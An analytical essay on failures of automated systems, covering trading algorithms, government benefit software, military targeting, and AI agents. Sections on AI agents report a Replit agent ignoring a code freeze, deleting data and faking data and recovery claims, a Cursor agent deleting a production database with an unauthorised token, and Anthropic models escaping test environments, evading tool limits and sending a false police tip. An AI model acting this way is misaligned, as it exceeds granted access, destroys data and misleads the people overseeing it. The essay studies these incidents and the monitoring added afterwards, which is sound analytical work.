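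The compliance review had a similar gap, because Knight's staff checked the firm's existing controls without looking for missing ones. Before the market access rule took effect, they listed those controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the certification, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. This wording was defective, but the SEC found that it was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying full compliance. Eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him also believed that Knight complied.

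This is better evidence of misplaced confidence than most inquiries provide, because the review and the signatures predate the failure. But it concerns the firm's controls in general. Nobody at Knight seems to have estimated how likely SMARS was to malfunction, so there is no estimate to call too low. The managers may have been careless rather than overconfident. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. An SEC official said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component failed.

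### The Flash Crash

The program at the centre of the official account of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 did what its user had told it to do, whereas Knight's software malfunctioned. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points that afternoon, then quickly recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points lower, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

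The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published their staffs' joint findings that September. The staffs traced the crash to an investor who wanted protection against a fall in share prices. According to WatersTechnology's summary, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished within 20 minutes. It could instead have negotiated one large sale, given the job to a broker or managed the trade itself.

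Tying sales to volume is meant to keep a large seller from overwhelming the market. It works if high volume means there are many willing buyers, but volume also rises when people panic. Suppose it doubles from 40,000 to 80,000 contracts a minute because other traders are rushing to sell. The algorithm then sells 7,200 contracts in the next minute instead of 3,600, just when buyers are hardest to find. A minimum price, or a pause after a sharp fall, would have broken this loop.

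The algorithm's contribution to the crash is less certain than the headlines suggested. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit". *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes a market already nervous about Europe's economy, in which buyers were becoming scarce before the big sale. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption from one market to others.

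Economists have also disagreed about what caused the Flash Crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that orders had become increasingly risky for market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) in the hours before the crash, which made these firms likely to withdraw. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) replied that the measure behind this argument peaked only after the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, which makes it harder to blame the crash on a sudden change in their behaviour. The Flash Crash is therefore weaker evidence about premature delegation than the Knight case. The investor probably made a mistake in giving its algorithm a rule with no price limit, but it is hard to say what would have happened that afternoon without that rule.

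### AI agents that deleted live data

Trading software does damage by repeating one kind of action. An AI agent chooses its own actions, and a single one can be enough.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes the code. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database of business executives, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the agent ignored explicit instructions and made up data to cover the error.

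The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback (returning the database to an earlier state) was impossible, and then wrote that "the rollback did work". The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data or overwritten the backup while starting again.

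The model violated an instruction, deleted data and gave wrong information about how to recover it. It could delete the data because it had permission to change the live database. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the system enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reported that the company responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving rollback and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, Masad also pointed out that users could already restore backups with one click.

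Replit and Lemkin were both deployers in this case. Replit decided what its agent could access by default, and Lemkin decided to let it work on an application with real data. Replit was better placed to prevent the problem because it could separate the databases for every customer at once. The OECD's entry on the case, which an AI system wrote, mistakenly describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin's posts show that he got the data back.

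A more serious deletion followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. Its founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it, using one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

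The agent was working on a test version of the software when it encountered a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token (a digital key) that would allow the deletion, and found one that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. The agent erred by guessing that deletion would solve the problem, using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose, and going ahead without requesting approval.

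Responsibility for the agent's access is harder to assign. The Freedom of the Press Foundation blames the loss partly on the decision to give the agent access to the live system. But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company hadn't realised the token allowed deletions. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's tokens had broad powers, its system required no confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

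Crane's complaint is reasonable, but PocketOS also left a key where an agent could find it. In practice, an agent has access to everything it can reach with the files and keys around it, whatever the deployer intended. Before launch, a deployer can list the keys on the machine and find out what each one permits. The deployer can also keep a recent backup where the agent can't touch it, which doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

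PocketOS eventually recovered its data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive stepped in after Crane's post drew wide attention, and that restoring the business took 30 hours. Recovering the files doesn't make up for what a rental firm loses when it has customers at the counter and no reservations for 30 hours. PocketOS was also fortunate that its host could help, since its own arrangements had left it no easy way to recover the data.

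An agent's own explanation of its actions deserves little trust. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, and his headline called its reply a "confession". The Verge warns that some details of the case come from the chatbot itself. Server logs are better evidence than the agent's reply, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any reliable record of why it acted.

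### AI agents on other people's systems

PocketOS could at least choose its own safeguards, but when an agent acts on someone else's system, the people at risk have no say in what access the agent gets.

In a small case at an Australian gym in August 2026, a man asked an agent called OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him into a popular class. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. The agent also removed another person from a waiting list, which the user had not asked it to do. The user had given it access to make bookings, and the flaw in the gym's software made the other actions possible. A gym can put someone back on a list, but only if it finds out before the class takes place.

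More serious incidents happened during tests of how well Anthropic's models could attack computer systems. For these tests, the company removes the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. An outside partner built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

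The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notified everyone affected. A notified company can repair its website, but taking down a malicious package does not help computers that have already installed it.

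The models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were, but the false information explains only part of their behaviour. Anthropic reports that when researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In their favour, the models kept to the exercise, never hid what they had done and in some cases tried to stop.

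In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. For most evaluations, it reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only afterwards. As a result, detection was slow. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026, until August. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, although a person could have stopped it at any time. Knight's staff, by contrast, could see the trouble within minutes but couldn't stop it.

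Anthropic has since added a monitor that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The monitor blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks its partners to check the environment before each evaluation, and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, the model has no instruction against using the internet.

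The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, which was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped enabling access as standard. OpenAI, by contrast, had sealed its test environment, but its models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Judged by access alone, OpenAI was the more careful deployer, and more of the blame in its case falls on the models and the software that should have contained them.

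Hacking tests are unusual, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its next report, published in October, covered a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
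- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool with which the model opened web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Police can discard a tip once they know it is false, but they can't recover any time they spent on it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, two days before it published the report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

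In that case, the model erred by inventing evidence and sending it to a real police force, but the deployer also erred by letting it practise filling in forms on the live internet, where someone receives them. A copy of the website would have been enough for most such tests. In the link-shortening cases, by contrast, Anthropic had set a limit and the model found a way past it. Such limits slow an agent down, but a deployer can't assume they will hold.

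Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Outsiders can't easily check this because the company didn't name most of the affected organisations, partly at their request. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the monitoring blocked every reported case. That is a reasonable first test but not a demanding one, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Knight's repairs after October 2011 might well have passed a similar test.

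### How often such deployments go well

Incident reports are good at establishing the order of events and which controls were missing but, like official inquiries, they leave out deployments that go well. The AI cases are an especially selective sample. Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, while a company whose agent found a similar key and didn't use it would have had no incident to post about.

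A failure rate needs a denominator, the number of times the failure could have happened. Rijo notes that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Anthropic's report on the four hacking incidents gives both, but the rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The company first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, or one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds, which makes the rate one in 120 million. Most of those runs probably offered little opportunity for such an incident, so the second rate is reassuring mainly because it includes so many harmless runs.

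The British test gives a better estimate of the rate for a model with hacking instructions, internet access and no safeguards. That rate was 21% (nine of 43 runs), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. It would be wrong to apply this figure to an agent that answers customers' emails, or the figure of one in 120 million to an agent with credentials for a live database.

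Continuous monitoring of ordinary work is more useful to a deployer. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or single responses. Even a rate this low can add up, because an agent may produce hundreds of responses in one task. At 0.01%, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a year, with 200 responses in each, would see 200 circumventions among 2 million responses. Most might be trivial, but the percentage doesn't show how many would involve something like a storage volume, and it leaves out any that the monitoring failed to recognise.

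## Official inquiries into automated benefits decisions

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to claim about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare benefits. The method was unlawful and often gave wrong results, and the government eventually cancelled or refunded the debts. Officials had received written warnings before the launch, but the software ran for more than four years.

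The main account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which was led by the former judge Catherine Holmes and had the power to compel evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) re-examined the conduct of six people and disagreed with some of her findings.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian law assesses income for these benefits fortnight by fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no pay. The tax office supplied only annual figures. Robodebt divided a person's annual pay by 26 and treated the result as her income in every fortnight of that year. When this average exceeded what she had reported for a fortnight, the software inferred that she had under-reported her income and been overpaid.

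Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simpler rule than the real one), someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$50. So the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

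Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady wages all year seldom need unemployment benefits. The method was therefore least reliable for many of the people it targeted.

The department invited each person to confirm or correct the figures, and if she did not show that they were wrong, it demanded the money. The system thus acted unless a person objected, and objecting took documents. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in late 2016 might need payslips more than five years old from an employer that no longer existed. (Michigan's unemployment system treated unanswered questions in a similar way, as signs of fraud.)

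The National Anti-Corruption Commission heard that compliance officers had long used income averaging as a last resort, after looking for payslips and asking employers. Robodebt skipped that search and used averaging on anyone who failed to respond. This made a large difference in practice, because an officer who asks the employer first will usually find out if someone worked for only half the year. The department could therefore learn very little from the old practice about how averaging would perform without the search. Some officials nevertheless sincerely believed that the change made no difference in principle.

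### Letters, debts and costs

The department had matched tax records to about 260,000 benefit recipients for 2013–14 but had the staff to review only about 30,000 cases a year. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, it was sending more than 20,000 automated notifications a week shortly before Christmas 2016. Information Age reports that the department aimed to do a usual year's work every week.

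Published counts of the people affected differ, mostly because they measure different things. Officials originally planned to pursue 866,857 cases in which someone might have under-reported income. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* gives 453,000 people and A$1.7 billion in debts, while Mortgage Business gives more than 400,000 people and A$1.73 billion. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement in 2021, counted about 433,000 people and at least A$1.763 billion. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. The gap between 433,000 and 453,000 people may come from different dates or definitions and hardly matters for judging the scheme. It matters more that the debts claimed far exceeded the money collected, because refunds go only to people who paid, and unpaid debts can also cause years of worry.

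In January 2015, officials expected the scheme to produce gross savings of A$1.2 billion. The Australian Greens cite the Royal Commission's conclusion that it had a net cost of A$565 million. In June 2026, SBS put the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and two class action settlements. That figure overstates the loss, since the government was never entitled to most of the money in the cancelled debts. The savings forecast was also overstated, because the savings depended on automatic averaging and officials had counted the resulting false debts as income for the budget.

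Holmes, who led the inquiry into the Robodebt scheme, concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Prime Minister Albanese quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. The number of such deaths is unknown, because suicide usually has several causes and no agency counted them.

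### What officials and ministers knew

Two departments were involved. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and designed the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for benefits policy and law. The documents that the two commissions collected give this sequence:

| Date | What officials or ministers learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | A DSS policy adviser wrote that averaging did not accord with the law and could give wrong debts | DSS staff planned to drop the idea but did not tell DHS |
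| December 2014 | A DSS lawyer advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | DSS did not tell DHS before Christmas |
| January 2015 | DSS told DHS in writing that the method did not accord with the law | DHS staff drafted a rebuttal |
| February 2015 | DHS told Scott Morrison, the social services minister, that DSS thought the law would have to change | Morrison authorised further work on the proposal |
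| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee received a proposal that did not disclose averaging and stated that no new law was necessary | The committee approved it |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated after public criticism | DSS misled the Ombudsman, who found in April that the scheme complied with the law |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm told DSS in draft advice that the method was unlawful | DSS left the advice in draft |
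| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law | The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November |

The deployer's own staff had identified the fault before the software made its first decision, but they did not pass on what they knew. One DSS official later testified that the proposal had seemed laughable, and another that it was bad enough to make them want to swear. Neither told DHS this at the time. In January 2015, DHS staff asked their own lawyers three questions but did not ask whether averaging was lawful, and the lawyers answered only what they had been asked.

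When the DSS objections arrived, a DHS official, Jason Ryman, sent colleagues his response and asked, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One replied that she didn't think there was any. This shows that the staff saw a risk but consulted each other about it.

DHS also had some evidence about accuracy. In November 2014, a project officer applied averaging to cases from 2010–11 and found an overpayment in 94% of them. This figure doesn't measure how many of the resulting debts would be correct. Another internal document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. Large errors in individual debts can produce an overall increase small enough to seem tolerable. For example, if 100 people each owe A$1,000 and the software doubles the debts of 13 of them, the total rises by 13%. In January 2015, a DSS official warned that averaging could produce incorrect debts in "a significant proportion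 of cases".

The proposal changed between February and March 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, told two DSS officials that the revised version would not involve averaging, and removed the references to it from the Cabinet paper. Yet it also found that by the time Cabinet approved the scheme, the same two officials knew that averaging was still in it. They had come to accept the DHS view that this was the old last-resort practice. So deception explains only part of what happened. (Whether the rest was overconfidence, pressure or self-protection needs other evidence.)

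The two commissions disagree most sharply about Morrison. Holmes found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew of the earlier legal advice and didn't ask why it had apparently been reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that ministers relied on departments for such questions, that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget, and that officials would probably have reassured him if he had asked. This reply seems a strong defence of his honesty, but it is a weaker answer to the criticism that a minister who has read that a plan needs a new law should notice when that need disappears.

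Public criticism did not end the scheme either. In September 2017, while others were questioning whether averaging was lawful, DSS lawyers sought advice to justify it, Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. DHS also hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme, then told it that a final report was unnecessary. Holmes's preface, reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, lists four oversight bodies that failed to hinder the scheme, including the tribunal that heard appeals.

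### Compensation and the six referrals

The first settlement paid victims about A$112 million in 2022. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, their lawyers appealed, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A notice from the Federal Court of Australia (2025) shows that the government would also pay up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The applicants and the company that funded the case proposed reserving A$403.55 million of the compensation for group members.

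About 125,000 people have registered. If all are eligible, they will receive an average of roughly A$3,200 each. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the funder was contesting its share. In September, Parliament passed a law to protect the payments from debt recovery and income tests. The Department of Social Services expects payments to start at the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). Some recipients will have waited more than ten years since the first letters.

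Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and the commission reopened the matter. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell, for misleading DSS in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison and three officials, including Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS. The former minister welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026).

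The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Key admissions came from its own hearings, and criminal courts cannot use them.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework unlawfully cut off benefits for 964 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024. A 2022 law had replaced "must" with "may" in the rule on cancelling benefits, but nobody changed the software to match. The new wording let officials spare someone who had, for example, missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. No inquiry has found that anyone lied about the system.

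The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the error to two teams in the employment department, DEWR. The policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would require. Services Australia, which made the payments, nearly caught the problem in April 2021, when it asked what removing "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

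After that, testing was unlikely to help. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, and the rules were what had become wrong.

The 2022 law came before the Robodebt inquiry, although some news stories present it as a response. The government introduced the bill in May 2021 and it took effect in April 2022, while Holmes began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. The inquiry did delay another part of the law, which required DEWR's head to issue rules protecting people who used its digital services. DEWR had drafted the rules, but after the Royal Commission it put them off so that they would match future rules for the whole government. By August 2025 it had still not issued them.

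Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request advice on the problem, received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but concluded that the draft advice gave DEWR enough reason to act without delay. There were 985 unlawful cancellations in about 27 months. If they were spread evenly, more than 300 came after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

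In both Australian cases, draft legal advice didn't lead to a system being stopped promptly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had recommended that DSS and Services Australia finalise such drafts within three months or record why not. The recommendation didn't cover DEWR, whose advice took about six months to finalise. Even three months is a long time while a system is cutting off incomes. A deployer can pause the system first and resolve the legal question afterwards, at the cost of paying some people a few weeks of benefits they might otherwise have lost.

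Another 45 people, not counted among the 964, lost their payments automatically after the July pause. DEWR had stopped cancellations under one section of the law, but the software continued to cancel payments under another section until DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September.

The remedy has also been slow. DEWR announced the pause in February 2025 and wrote to the affected people that June. It decided to compensate only those who would have kept their benefits if an official had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended payment for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. Anyone who wanted more had to make another claim.

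In a second report that month, the Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach unfair. It left people to find evidence from up to three years earlier because of an error they hadn't made. Many were badly placed to do so. A quarter of them had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness, and 46% were First Nations people, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

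DEWR's approach is partly reasonable, because a lawful decision might also have gone against some of the 313 people it did not recommend for payment. But nobody made that decision at the time, and reconstructing it years later from sparse records favours the agency. Deloitte concluded in June 2025 that it could not vouch for the system's decisions in general, so more affected people may be found beyond these 964.

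### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. A repayment rule and the officials who applied it caused much of the harm, although people often describe the case as a scandal about an algorithm.

The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give benefit applications a risk score, and employees checked those with the highest scores. In a 2020 investigation, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was, for part of the time, whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The regulator judged this unlawful and discriminatory because the tax authority did not need that information to assess risk. It also found that the tax authority had kept data on the second nationalities of 1.4 million people. In December 2021, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

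The model could put a family under suspicion, but an all-or-nothing rule determined how much the family had to repay. A Dutch parliamentary committee examined this rule in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020). Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share could lose the entire benefit for the year.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000 of it. The parent owes the other €2,000 but pays only €1,500. About 96% of the cost has been paid, so a proportionate rule would reclaim about €417 of the benefit. The all-or-nothing rule reclaims all €10,000. Under such a rule, even a small error by a model or an official can ruin a family, and a more accurate model would not help a parent who really had made a small mistake.

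Officials also acted against whole groups. While investigating one childminding agency, they stopped the benefits of hundreds of its customers without first establishing that each had done something wrong. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in March 2017 that it had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, so, as in Robodebt, the deployer failed to act on information it already had.

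The committee blamed several institutions. Parliament had passed a strict law with little room for hardship, ministers wanted results against fraud, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed proportionate repayment. It is hard to attribute the tax authority's conduct only to overconfidence in its methods, because judges had repeatedly told it that the harshest part was lawful. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

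The state offered each wronged parent at least €30,000. For some this was more than they had repaid, but it could not restore a lost home, a broken marriage, or any years a child had spent in care because of the scandal. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,675 children of affected parents whom the authorities had placed in care between 2015 and 2021. It is uncertain how many of these placements the scandal caused. When Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones, it did not find that the scandal had made child protection measures more common.

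### What inquiries can establish

The great advantage of these inquiries is that they can compel evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained about 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The documents proved more useful than the witnesses' memories, because an email from January 2015 can't be influenced by what its author learned in 2019. The Commission quoted emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what had happened was "so lacking".

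Inquiries without access to such documents can reach the wrong conclusion. In 2017 the Ombudsman received the 2014 DSS legal advice, a newer and more favourable opinion, and a false explanation of why the two differed. DSS withheld the instructions that would have exposed the explanation as false. The Ombudsman's finding that the scheme was lawful then helped keep it running for two more years.

Compelled evidence is weaker on what people believed. The two Australian commissions worked from largely the same documents but reached different conclusions about four of the six people. For example, Holmes rejected Morrison's evidence that he had been told averaging was an established practice. The later investigators heard that officers had long used it as a last resort, though they did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison this. They had more testimony, but they took it ten years after the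 events, from witnesses who knew the outcome and had reputations to protect. A reader can be confident where the two commissions agree, as on what DSS wrote to DHS in January 2015, but findings about who understood what deserve more caution.

Hindsight also affects judgments about what would have prevented the harm. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt in its original form. This is plausible, because the DSS advisers saw the problem clearly in 2014. But lawyers drafted the 2022 change to the compliance system, and they didn't anticipate that the software would ignore the change. Legal advice would have helped in that case only if somebody had first shown the lawyers what happened when an official pressed the button.

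## Investigations of automated and AI-assisted military targeting

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, recorded its own data. This let Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation that summer, compare what the system had displayed with what the crew had reported.

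Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The airliner's transponder, a device that answers radar signals with an identifying code, sent a civilian code, but one operator also reported a military code of the kind F-14s used. Investigators thought the military code had probably come from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because the operator had kept his equipment set to that spot while the airliner flew on.

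The crew had trained to defend the ship against air attack. Its rules required it to challenge an unidentified aircraft by radio and allowed the captain to fire first if he judged that the aircraft meant to attack. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time, and he had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

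Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He blamed the crew's stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. Once somebody had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew interpreted later readings to fit the attack they expected. The displays also made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, because the large screens left out altitude and an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small one.

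Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that Aegis labelled the airliner with a fighter icon and the crew deferred to it, which would make the shootdown an example of automation bias. Fogarty's findings fit that account badly. A person first misidentified the aircraft, and the crew overlooked accurate data from Aegis, including an altitude reading that would have given them good reason to hold fire.

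### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, can fire by itself or wait for an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide and couldn't easily consult anyone with a wider view, because the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The Ministry found that the crew was fully trained, but that the training had focused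 on recognising generic threats and had neglected false alarms.

On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that crews had begun keeping their launchers on standby after the Tornado incident, so that the system couldn't fire without their action. When a missile warning came, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. The software was still in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order.

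A 2005 review of Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to discuss each missile. In Iraq, though, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

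This is the same rare-event problem that affects fraud detection. If the system had misidentified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms for nine real missiles. This understates the risk, because one flight could pass within range of many batteries, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters. A battery that performed very well in tests could therefore still be dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying.

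The board also blamed poor identification equipment and weak links between batteries, and it recommended giving operators more control. More control would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the operators had also had other information to check the software against. They had a minute to decide, received no answer from the aircraft's identification equipment and had little contact with other units.

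### How Maven turns data into proposed targets

Aegis and Patriot react to objects already in the air. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon, helps officers choose what to attack. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

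Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that officers use Maven to plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise relevant documents. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and compare ways of attacking them, including the fuel and munitions each would need.

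People still carry out several steps when Maven is used for targeting. Intelligence analysts maintain the lists of known sites, and targeting officers must confirm that each site is a lawful military objective. Military lawyers review the targets, commanders decide whether to strike, and reviewers check the list again in the last day or two before a strike. Analysts then assess the damage. Under the rules, Maven therefore only recommends targets, but the rules don't show how much of the decision people make in practice, as with the reviewer who has two minutes for each file.

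The kind of target also matters. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. A naval base that has stood in the same place for decades is a "deliberate" target, which officers select well ahead of time from intelligence and satellite images.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while pupils were waiting for their parents to collect them. It is the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the account below relies mainly on journalists, satellite images and unnamed officials.

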